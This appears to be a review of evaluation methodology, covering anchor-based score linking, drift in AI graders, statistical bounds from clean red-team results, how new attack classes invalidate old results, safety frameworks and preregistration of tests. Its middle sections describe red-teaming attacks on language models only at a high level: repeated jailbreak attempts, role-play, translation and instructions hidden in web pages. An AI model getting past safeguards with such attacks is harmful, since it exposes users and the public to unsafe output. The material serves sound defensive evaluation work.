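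Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, tried this method on two collections of capability tests. One had six datasets and 395 models from a public leaderboard, and the other had the 57 subjects of MMLU and 428 models. They added the datasets one at a time in random order and predicted each test model's score on the newest dataset. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not grow as they added datasets. Refitting everything at each step took more computation and was no more accurate.

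The gain over random sampling was modest. On the leaderboard data, the predicted and actual rankings correlated at 0.88 with 25 anchors per dataset and 0.82 with 25 random questions. With 100 questions, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.91. On MMLU, 50 anchors per subject did no better than 50 random questions, and that many is already a fifth of the benchmark. The better reason to freeze anchors is to keep models tested on different datasets at different times on one scale.

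Habba and colleagues chose anchors by grouping items with similar properties and taking the most representative item from each group. Choosing the items with the highest discrimination instead led to substantially larger errors, because those items were bunched in a narrow part of the range. If a capability jump puts new models far above that part of the range, evaluators could hardly use those anchors to place the models on the old scale.

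The method also needs many reference models. On the leaderboard data, results were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at about 100, though 25 were enough on MMLU. A safety team could collect results from that many models for short questions, but could hardly do so for long tasks.

None of this shows that the link would hold after a jump in capability. The project's online summary doesn't say whether the test models were newer or stronger than the reference models. The leaderboard data probably come from early 2024, because an older study, *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024), used the same leaderboard and the same number of models. That study tested its predictions on the most recent models, and its best method estimated their MMLU scores from 100 questions with an average error of 1.9 points. But those models were all released within three weeks of each other,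 right after the reference models. If Habba and colleagues split the same data by date, their test models would be only weeks newer than the latest reference models.

Maia Polo and colleagues warn that a rapid increase in capability may cause errors and, like Hofmann and colleagues, recommend recalibrating periodically with newer models. Recalibrating corrects the item values but shifts the scale, so old scores no longer mean the same thing. Freezing the values instead keeps old and new scores comparable, but the frozen values may no longer describe how current models respond to the items.

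### Extending a safety scale beyond its reference models

Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, applied frozen anchors to safety. They built separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones, following instructions and holding to a correct answer when the user pushes back. Nine open models served as references and answered each item 40 times. Leaving out any one model and placing it on the scale set by the other eight changed its estimated ability by at most 0.08 units.

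The team then tested five models from other families. In 7 of the 20 combinations of model and scale, the new model fell outside the range of the nine reference models. When this happens, the program is designed to write about 50 new items near the new model's level, give them to the reference models, and place the items on the old scale.

Falcon-H1R-7B was the most extreme case. The full set of anchors put its ability to refuse harmful requests at 3.60, compared with 1.05 for the strictest reference model. A short adaptive test put it at 4.91. Adding the new items brought the estimate to 3.28 with the full set and 3.12 with the short test. The reported standard errors for these last two estimates are 0.03 and 0.05, but they were calculated as if the items' difficulties were known exactly. The spread between the estimates gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

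Repeated attempts make this extension possible. None of the nine reference models would usually pass an item at difficulty 3.3, but the strictest should pass about 4 times in 40. Wang and colleagues can therefore estimate the difficulty of an item that would probably look impossible if each model tried it once. At difficulty 8, however, the strictest model would pass about once in 1,000 attempts, so 40 attempts would almost certainly produce no passes. Frozen anchors and new items can extend a scale some way past the reference models, but if the jump in difficulty is large enough, testers still can't link the new items to the old scale.

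Falcon's results also show why refusal and over-refusal need separate scales. Falcon scored below every reference model at answering harmless requests, which fits the trade-off between the two traits found in other models. Anchors for one trait can't link scores on the other.

### Recalibrating a bank that never stops changing

Some item banks, such as the one for the Duolingo English Test, change so often that they have no clear old or new version. The test is a language exam for people that uses automatically generated questions. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update its bank without refitting all past answers. The method calibrates each quarter separately, links the quarters through shared items and combines the results.

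Because discrimination varies between items, the link needs a stretch as well as a shift:

old ability = A × new ability + B

The program first fits a rough link, then removes the tenth of the anchors that deviate most and refits, up to five times. It then chooses A and B so that each anchor's curve, which gives the expected score at every ability, matches as closely as possible in the two quarters. In this step, it gives more weight to anchors with more answers and limits the influence of anchors that fit badly. Individual anchors can change, as long as the changes roughly cancel out across the whole set.

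Combining the quarters can make estimates of an item's difficulty look more precise than they are. Each quarter's estimate rests partly on people's answers and partly on a prediction from the item's features. Suppose the answers and the prediction each contribute 10 units of information per quarter. Adding up four quarters gives 80 units, but this counts much the same prediction four times. Counting it once gives 50, so the simple sum makes the standard error about a fifth too small. Jewsbury and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the repeated predictions and adding a single one back.

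Over four quarters, the resulting item difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from one large analysis of all the data, and the discriminations at 0.991. This is strong evidence that the shortcut reproduces the full analysis. But an anchor that leaked early in the year would distort both, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. The exam had hundreds of thousands of test-takers each quarter, and their average ability presumably changes little. A safety team has perhaps a few dozen models, and the newest may be far more capable than the rest.

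The screening step is easier to adopt, but it lets testers cherry-pick. If they see the new model's score before deciding which anchors are no longer reliable, they can remove the ones that lower it. The Duolingo method avoids this by setting the share of anchors to remove and the number of rounds in advance. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) screens out items that are unusually easy or hard for one family of models, and it takes a further precaution. It splits the models' owners into two groups and uses the answers from one group's models to choose the items that score the other's, so that no company's models influence which items count towards their own scores.

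### When the grader changes

Anchor items keep the questions comparable, but changing the grader can still shift the scores. If the company kept last year's replies, it can correct for this by having the new grader judge them too. Suppose the old grader judged 92% of last year's model's replies safe, and the new grader judges 88% of this year's model's replies safe. If the new grader judges only 85% of last year's replies safe, this year's model has improved by 3 points rather than declined by 4.

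Testers should therefore store replies as well as scores. They should also run the old grader on the new replies if they still can, because two graders may differ more on one model's replies than on another's. Neither comparison shows which grader is right, so people also have to label some of the replies.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses human labels to monitor AI products whose replies a language model continuously grades. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has changed. Li's program keeps a fixed set of old replies with human labels and regularly has the current grader score some of them again. Because the replies and labels stay the same, any change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels must come from the grader. The program uses a statistical test that remains valid however often the team checks the results.

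The program detected a change of grader much more often when there were more anchors and the grader rescored them more frequently. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as grader, average scores on most of the grading criteria rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new replies, the program detected the change in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every twenty replies, it detected the change in only 4. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger set of anchors.

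Too few anchors can also lead the team to identify the wrong cause. In a test with a large artificial shift in the grader, the smaller set was so slow to reveal the shift that the program attributed it to the product in 48 of 60 runs. The rule also has the program attribute the change to the grader when the grader and the product change together, so a team that stops there could miss a real decline in safety.

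Two preregistered studies from 2026 measured how much graders change between versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded student essays. All five version changes made the grading detectably harsher or more lenient, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. One grader became unavailable partway through the study when its provider restricted access, which could happen to any safety team that relies on a hosted grader.

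In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of graders score machine-learning research proposals. They compared the shift in scores on 48 anchors with the shift on a larger pool of other proposals. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, where positive numbers mean the new version was stricter.

| Change of grader | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals |
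|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.30 | +0.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.65 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | +0.45 | +0.73 |

Newer graders were not always stricter. The shift in scores on the anchors closely matched the shift in the pool only for Qwen. The anchors overstated the shift for Gemma, whose shift on other proposals could be due to chance, and understated it for GPT.

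The averages also hide more serious changes. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each. The new Gemma was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fix its scores.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grading calls before a new grader goes into use. If nearly all the scores are the same, the team shouldn't use the grader. If the ranking of the replies has changed more than repeated grading would explain, the team should regrade the old replies. If only the average has moved, the team can adjust the scores. The researchers set the thresholds after seeing much of their data, then froze them and applied them to two later version changes. The GPT change met the audit's criteria for adjusting the scores. The adjustment helped, but 19% of proposals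 in the larger pool still passed under one version of the grader and failed under the other, down from 33%.

None of these studies graded replies to harmful requests. Safety graders often give only a pass or a fail, so a change in strictness matters mainly for borderline replies, such as a refusal that still contains half of a recipe. Anchors need to include plenty of these. If 10 of 200 anchors are borderline and a new grader changes half of them from pass to fail, the anchor score falls by only 2.5 points. But if 30% of the new model's replies are borderline, the same change lowers its score by 15 points.

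### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

One way to avoid leaks is to ask about future events. A model that is asked in January "Will this company report a data breach by 30 June?" can't have memorized the answer, because the answer doesn't exist yet, so testers can even publish the question.

Events can still spoil such questions. If the company reports a breach in February, a model with web search that takes the test in March can look up the answer. The January model had to forecast it, so the two models' scores on that question can't be compared. A question can also become void, for example if the company closes or the agency that was to publish the figure stops publishing it.

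Testers should write the rules for replacing or removing questions before they see any forecasts. A simple rule is to compare only models that answered on the same day, and to remove a void question for all of them. Testers should also decide in advance who can declare a question void, since voiding a question may change which model wins.

Scoring questions as soon as they are settled biases the results. A question about whether something will happen by June can be settled as "yes" at any time, but usually becomes "no" only at the deadline. Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with a 30% chance of "yes". The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no", so lower scores are better. At the deadline, a model that always forecasts 30% will average about 0.21, and a model that always forecasts 90% will average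 about 0.57. But if 15 of the events have happened by March and the testers score only those, the first model gets 0.49 and the second gets 0.01. Testers can prevent this by scoring each question only after its deadline, even if the answer is known sooner.

Forecasting questions also make poor anchor items. Once a question is settled, its answer is public, so later models may have seen it in training. Scores on different batches have to be linked through shared forecasters instead, for example by having one old model answer every new batch. But the old model's knowledge becomes outdated, so it may do worse each year even if the questions are no harder. Access to current news would reduce this problem but not remove it.

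The delay is a bigger obstacle for release decisions. A company that wants to launch a model in two weeks can't wait until June for its score. It could use questions that will be settled within days, but those test only short-range forecasting. It could also compare the model's forecasts with those of skilled people, but this would measure agreement rather than accuracy and penalize a model that forecasts better than they do.

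A large batch of questions can contain less evidence than its size suggests. If 40 of 100 questions depend on the same election, one unexpected result can decide all 40, and a model may score well because it predicted that one result correctly.

Forecasting questions work only for abilities that can be checked against later events. No future event will show whether a model should have refused a request for a poison recipe, so refusal tests still need private items, anchors and people to label the replies.

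## What a clean red-team result means after threats change

A refusal test covers only the attacks testers include, even with private items, sound anchors and careful labels. Suppose a model resists all 1,000 attacks in a red-team suite in March, and in June someone publishes a new kind of attack. The attacks sampled in the suite determine what the company can still conclude from the March result.

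### What a red-team suite samples

A red-team suite samples users, tools and settings as well as attacks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red-teaming as measurement, describes the sample with a threat model, which specifies the mix of harmful goals, the attack conditions (such as one message or a long conversation) and what counts as a successful attack. A failure rate applies only to the threat model the testers used.

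The software around the model matters too. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes testing a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. Two customer-service assistants may reply identically to an attack, but if only one can issue refunds, only that one can lose the company money.

Users also differ in how often they try, and a suite that tries each attack once represents only those who give up after one refusal. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 392 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Stanford AIMS Lab describes an experiment in which Chouldechova and colleagues sent harmful requests without jailbreaks to an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a successful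 attack.

### The bound from finding no failures

A clean result can't establish that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out a rate at 95% confidence if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is

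upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is close to 3/n, so 1,000 clean trials give a bound of about 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to public test suites. A model that passed all 520 prompts in AdvBench would have a bound of 0.57%, or about one failure in 174.

A rate of 0.3% can still mean many failures in a popular product. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests to get the expected number of failures. If users send a million requests a day like those in the suite, 1,000 clean trials are compatible with up to 3,000 failures a day.

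The bound assumes that trials are independent, but in many test suites they aren't. Testers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, so a model that resists one version will probably resist the others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends using a statistical model of the correlation to calculate published bounds.

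Independent trials are even scarcer when people do the red-teaming. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would require a different expert to start from the beginning.

Reports don't always make clear what they count. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts. For four of them, the model gave a response that was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts produce a harmful response at least once in five tries, but not how often a single response is harmful, which matters more to users.

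The grader can also miss failures. If it detects half of them, 1,000 clean trials limit the rate of detectable failures to 0.3% and the true failure rate to 0.6%.

### When a new attack type appears

Suppose the 1,000 trials were independent, the grader was accurate and the suite matched how people used the model in March. By June, a new type of attack makes up 2% of use, and nobody has tested the model against it. The model could fail every time. If the other 98% of use is the same as before, the old bound still applies to that part, and the bound for all use is

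0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.3%

This is nearly eight times the original bound, although the model is the same.

More clean trials of the old attacks could shrink the 0.3% to almost nothing, but they can't bring the overall bound below 2%, because the new attack contributes its full 2 percentage points until it is tested. Running 50 clean trials of the new attack would lower the bound to about 0.5%. That figure is conservative because it splits the 5% allowance for error evenly between the two samples.

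The 2% share is uncertain because attackers repeat what works. If the new attack spreads to 10% of use, the bound rises to 10.3%. Testers would have to estimate the share from usage logs, where a successful attack may look like an ordinary conversation. The share matters less for the most severe harms, since one working recipe for a weapon may be enough to cause them.

### Three conditions for a clean result

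Kaur argues that testers can draw conclusions about real use only if a test meets three conditions: statistical sufficiency, distributional validity and structural generalization.

Statistical sufficiency means having enough trials to detect the failure rates that matter. The table gives the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes every trial.

| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
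|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would almost always pass.

Kaur also measures how far a clean result should shift belief from one failure rate to another half as high. After 520 clean trials, the odds of the higher rate fall by a factor of about 14 if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%.

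Kaur concludes from this that when harm is common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true, but a single failure does not always favour the higher rate. At a rate of 1%, testers should expect about five failures in 520 trials, so even a result with one failure favours the lower rate. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the higher rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%. As Kaur notes, a reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean trials can disprove.

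For very rare harms, collecting more prompts stops being practical. If testers can run at most 100,000, a clean result can't halve the odds that a model has a particular harm rate when that rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For such harms, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence, or on attacks that are much better at telling safe and unsafe models apart. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then be as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed against 90% of both, its failure wouldn't help testers tell them apart. These percentages are illustrative. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need to run the campaign on a model known to be unsafe. A new attack class can make that measurement obsolete too, because a campaign that reliably finds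 older weaknesses may miss the ones the new attacks exploit.

Distributional validity means that the test inputs resemble real use. A suite of any size can lack it, as the June example shows. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. On a measure of text similarity, prompts from the benchmarks scored about 0.18 against each other and less than 0.06 against the user queries. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary use, though any collection on a single theme would probably resemble itself more than general conversation. Whether they represent real attacks is still unknown, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

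Structural generalization means that the model avoids the harm however the request is worded. A model may refuse a request in plain English but comply when the user translates it, encodes it or presents it as fiction. To check this, testers can rephrase the same requests in many ways and keep some families of attack out of both safety training and the main test suite. If the model fails much more often on the held-out families, its clean result on the main suite mostly reflects familiarity with those attacks. A small difference in failure rates is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about future attacks because the held-out ones had already been invented.

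Kaur reports that seven of eight widely used suites are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every item. But none is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in a new model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would take about 3,700 prompts per model. These results depend on assumed failure rates and the size of each suite, so they don't rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight don't test whether attackers can get harmful replies, since XSTest measures over-refusal and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions.

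Kaur also reviewed nine public reports on frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the reports described how the trials depended on one another. The newest report dates from May 2025, so the review can't show whether reporting improved in 2026. Kaur adds that METR, AISI and Anthropic address structural generalization more directly than the other two conditions, but doesn't publish the comparison behind this judgement.

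### Reweighting old results to a new mix of use

Testers don't always need new trials when use changes. If people start using more of one known attack and less of another, testers can give the old results new weights. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a chapter from the same textbook, defines the weight of each result as

weight = share of this type in the new use / share of this type in the old trials

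The new estimate is the weighted average of the old results. Suppose the suite contained three types of attack, and the model failed 25 of the 1,000 trials.

| Attack type | Trials | Failures | Share of new use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 600 | 6 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Role-play | 300 | 9 | 30% | 1 |
| Long conversation | 100 | 10 | 40% | 4 |

The original failure rate was 2.5%. With the new weights it is (0.5 × 6 + 1 × 9 + 4 × 10) / 1,000, or 5.2%. The model is no worse at resisting any of the attacks, but people now use the most effective one more often.

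Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because a few results count heavily. The chapter's measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 488, so the 1,000 reweighted trials give an estimate about as precise as 488 unweighted trials would.

If the model had passed all 1,000 trials, even the figure of 488 trials would be too optimistic. The reweighted failure rate would still be zero, and 488 trials would give an upper bound of about 0.6%. But 100 clean trials of long conversations allow a failure rate of up to 3% on that type. If long conversations make up 40% of use, they alone could produce an overall failure rate of 1.2%. Testers should therefore calculate a bound for each type of attack before combining them.

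Reweighting old results is legitimate only if the old sample included every type of attack in the new mix and the model still responds to each type as it did before. The new attack in the June example was not in the old sample, so there are no results for it to reweight.

The second condition fails if the company retrains the model, rewrites its standing instructions or gives it a new tool. Stanford AIMS Lab calls such a change concept drift and warns that reweighting cannot correct for it. Concept drift can also happen unnoticed within a category. If attackers get better at role-play between March and June, the role-play category may keep the same share of use, but its old failure rate no longer applies. Testers can check for this by running a small sample of recent attacks from each category and comparing the results with the old ones.

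### Choosing items for coverage or for difficulty

Because reweighting works only for attacks that were in the suite, the range of attacks testers sampled matters. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two ways to spend 50 hours of red-teaming. Fifty people could spend an hour each trying a wide range of attacks, or five experts could spend ten hours each on a single type. The broad approach covers more of what attackers might do, while the deep one produces harder attacks, which better distinguish between models that already resist the easy ones.

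Suppose a team has 1,000 trials and ten known types of attack. If it divides the trials equally and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate for each type is below about 3%. If it instead runs 910 trials on the type it considers hardest and ten on each of the others, and again finds no failures, the bound is 0.3% for the hardest type and 26% for each of the others. If one of those other types later becomes popular, the team will know very little about how often it succeeds.

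The concentrated design makes more sense if a model that resists hard attacks also resists easy ones. This assumption, which is also used in item response models, is often reasonable within one type of attack but much weaker across types. A model that resists an expert's long attempt to persuade it may still follow a crude instruction hidden in a web page, because the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

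Hard test items inflate the failure rate, just as oversampling risky requests does. A suite filled with attacks that beat the previous model helps testers find weaknesses and compare models, but they can't use it to predict how often users will see a failure unless they know how common such attacks are in real use.

Counting attack types is not enough to establish coverage. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories an automated attacker reached. One successful attack in each category would give the maximum score, and a threat outside the six couldn't affect it. The paper partly compensates with a separate novelty score, which measures how much each attack differs from known ones.

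A test suite that has to last should put coverage first. Testers can set a minimum number of trials for each type of attack, then vary the difficulty within each type. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends writing targets for both into a test specification. It also values open-ended red-teaming for discovering new kinds of failure, though not as a standardized measurement. A team could reserve part of its budget for this work and add the failures it finds to the next version of the suite.

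### When a result should expire

Even a broad suite becomes outdated, and how much of its result survives depends on what changed.

| Change | What testers can keep | What they need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Users shift between attacks already in the suite | The results for each type | Reweight them |
| Someone publishes a new class of attack | The results for the old attacks | Test the new class, and until then count its share of use as possible failures |
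| The model gets a new tool or access to new data | The results for attacks that can't exploit it | Rerun the attacks that could |
| The company retrains the model | A baseline for comparison | Rerun the suite |

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that model updates, new tools and changes to the surrounding software can each invalidate old evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to state in advance what would make them reconsider a test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that outside reviewers ask how long a safety argument stays valid and what model behaviour would invalidate it.

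Srivastava proposes a way to avoid repeating every test after every change. Each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, marked as critical, relevant or peripheral. A major change invalidates the evidence if the component is critical, requires a retest if it is relevant, and requires only a review if it is peripheral. A small patch to a critical component also requires only a review. Small patches could add up to a large change, and Srivastava lets each company set its own limit on them.

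The listed components, such as the model, its tools and its data, are all parts of the company's own system. A new attack changes none of them, so testers would have to add it as a separate trigger, which the method allows. Srivastava has tried the method only on an invented example.

The EU has a policy with written conditions of this kind. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Commission released its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

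The code's safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to update a model's risk report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined their case for accepting the risks. Its examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power for the model's answers
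- changes in how people use the model or build it into other systems
- serious incidents and near misses, including those with similar models
- developments that undermine the external validity of earlier tests, meaning how well they predict behaviour outside the test

The code doesn't specifically name new attack classes, but one that was missing from the suite would fit the last example. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

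The code also requires an updated report every six months for a company's most capable models, but a company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. This exception is a poor fit for red-team results. In the June example, the model is the same as in March, so the company could skip the update. It would reassess the model only if it noticed the new attack and judged it serious enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly objects to testing schedules that depend on noticing a capability jump, because by the time the jump is noticed, it may be too large for the safeguards.

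OpenAI has adopted a version of this rule. Every six months it decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities haven't materially changed. It also records foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk, and these could include a new class of attack.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a firmer schedule, with a new risk report every three to six months whether or not the models have changed. Between reports, the policy requires extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed, but not when someone discovers a new attack. The published risk analysis could therefore be up to six months behind the threat, although Anthropic says it continually assesses jailbreaks through red-teaming, threat intelligence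 and rewards for people who report them.

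## Writing down the test plan before the model exists

If a company waits until a new attack appears to decide whether its old result still counts, it can choose the answer it prefers. Testers have the same freedom if they settle the details of a test after seeing the scores. Preregistration removes most of that freedom. Before collecting results, the testers file a dated plan that they can't alter, so readers can see which decisions they made in advance.

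Medicine adopted preregistration early. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Psychologists followed after a large project repeated published studies and found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the originals. Preregistered studies now tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This is what we would expect if preregistration removed false findings, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

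Machine learning has the same problem, because a researcher can try two versions of a question and publish only the more impressive result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes research that predicted how often people would repost something on social media. Predictions of whether a post would get at least ten reposts were close to 100% accurate, because few posts get that many. Predictions of the number of reposts explained only about 35% of the variation.

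### What the testers can fix in advance

Suppose a company wants to show that its next chat model refuses harmful requests. The table gives a plan that it could register.

| Part of the plan | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model gives harmful help on fewer than 1% of requests of ten listed kinds | Redefining success after a bad score |
| Eligible model | The first chat model the company offers to the public after 1 March, in the exact version it will release | Testing several versions and reporting the best |
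| Items | 1,000 requests drawn at random from a bank of 8,000 | Picking requests the model handles well |
| Prompts and effort | The full text of all instructions, with one attempt per request | Adding a cautious instruction just for the test |
| Scoring | A named version of the grader, its instructions, and 200 replies for people to check | Switching to a lenient grader |
| Exclusions | Rerun a blank reply once, then count it as a failure | Dropping inconvenient replies |
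| Threshold | The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is below 1% | Moving the pass mark |
| Decision | If the model fails, the company retrains it and tests it on a new draw of items before release | Explaining the failure away |

If the trials are independent, this threshold allows at most four failures in 1,000. Putting the number in the plan prevents anyone from later dismissing a fifth failure as a technicality.

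A company may want its model to score low on a test of dangerous capabilities, and it can get a low score by giving the model too little time, too few attempts or poor tools. The plan should therefore set a minimum testing effort as well as a maximum.

Leaving a few choices open can substantially raise the chance of clearing a model that should fail. Suppose the testers haven't decided which of two graders to use, whether to count blank replies, or whether to keep ambiguous items. These three choices give eight versions of the result. If each version had an independent 5% chance of clearing such a model, at least one would clear it 34% of the time. The real figure would be lower because the versions share most of their replies, but it would still be above 5%.

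Some details, such as the exact version of the model, don't exist when the testers first write the plan. Hofman and colleagues deal with a similar problem by registering in two stages, before training and before the final test. A safety team could register the claim, scoring and threshold before the company trains the model, then add the version and settings just before the test.

The plan in the table requires a new draw of items after a failure, because the company might otherwise retrain the model until it passed the old ones. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a paper about a system that writes personalized content, applies this rule to its own study. The team limited how many changes it could make to the system, kept a record of all failed attempts, and did not allow data it had already seen to count as fresh evidence for a later version.

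### Committing to secret items

Testers can publish most of a plan, but if they publish the test questions, later models may memorize them. There are three ways to commit to questions without publishing them.

The cheapest way to prove that a test plan was written in advance is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it before the model arrives. A standard program called SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. After the test, the testers show the file to an auditor, who runs the program again and checks that the strings match.

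If the file is short, outsiders may be able to guess its contents. For example, if it held only a pass mark in whole percentages, anyone could fingerprint every possible mark and find the match. Testers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before fingerprinting it. They can also fingerprint each item separately, which lets them reveal a disputed item later and keep the others secret.

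The Manifund funding appeal *PRML* describes a working version of a free tool of the same name. The tool writes nine details of a test into a file, creates a digital fingerprint of the file and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. Its developer says this proves only that the testers fixed the pass mark in advance, not that the result is correct. The tool also can't yet link the plan to records of the run, so a company could register one test suite and run another.

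A fingerprint doesn't show how many others the company has made, either. The company could fingerprint ten test suites, run them all and publish only the file for the one it passed. To rule this out, readers need a register that lists every plan the company has filed.

The second way is to give the items to an outside custodian, who runs the test and reports the result. Similarly, organizers of prediction contests have long kept the test answers secret from contestants. In 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched a program that evaluates models on test data they have not been exposed to, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. The program will start with models that handle images as well as text.

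Unlike a fingerprint, a custodian can confirm which items the model received and how many times the test ran. But the company and the public must trust the custodian, and the items may still leak during the test. If the model runs on the company's servers, the company could record every question.

The third way is a public random draw. The testers number the items in the bank, publish the bank's fingerprint and announce that the winning numbers of a certain lottery will be the random seed. The company must freeze the model before the lottery is drawn. Then nobody can know in advance which items the model will face, and anyone with access to the bank can repeat the draw.

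A public seed matters because testers who generate their own could try several and keep the one with the most favourable result. Suppose a model fails 10% of a large bank and the testers draw 100 items. If they try 20 seeds and report the lowest failure rate, it will typically be about 5%. Readers of the file would see no sign of this, because each of the 20 samples is random.

The three methods work well together. A custodian could hold a bank of test questions that the testers have fingerprinted and draw from it by lottery, so no single party has to be trusted with everything.

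### Registering an analysis for the next model

In most sciences, preregistration works because the data don't exist when researchers commit to a plan. This is harder to arrange with language models, because once a company has released a model, anyone can run an experiment on it, look at the result and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the plan for a model that has not come out yet.

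Their study is about researchers using language models to label data, rather than testing the models themselves. This increasingly common practice makes it easy to p-hack, or try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. For example, a nutrition researcher might ask a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment, then reword the prompt until the answer is yes.

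The protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the analysis on existing models.
2. Register the whole procedure, with a rule that defines which future models are eligible.
3. Wait for the first eligible model.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

The rule for selecting models must be exact enough for a stranger to decide whether any new release qualifies. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the eligible model families and setting measurable conditions, such as a minimum benchmark score or a maximum price. They also want researchers to specify what happens if a new family appears or a model gives too many unusable answers.

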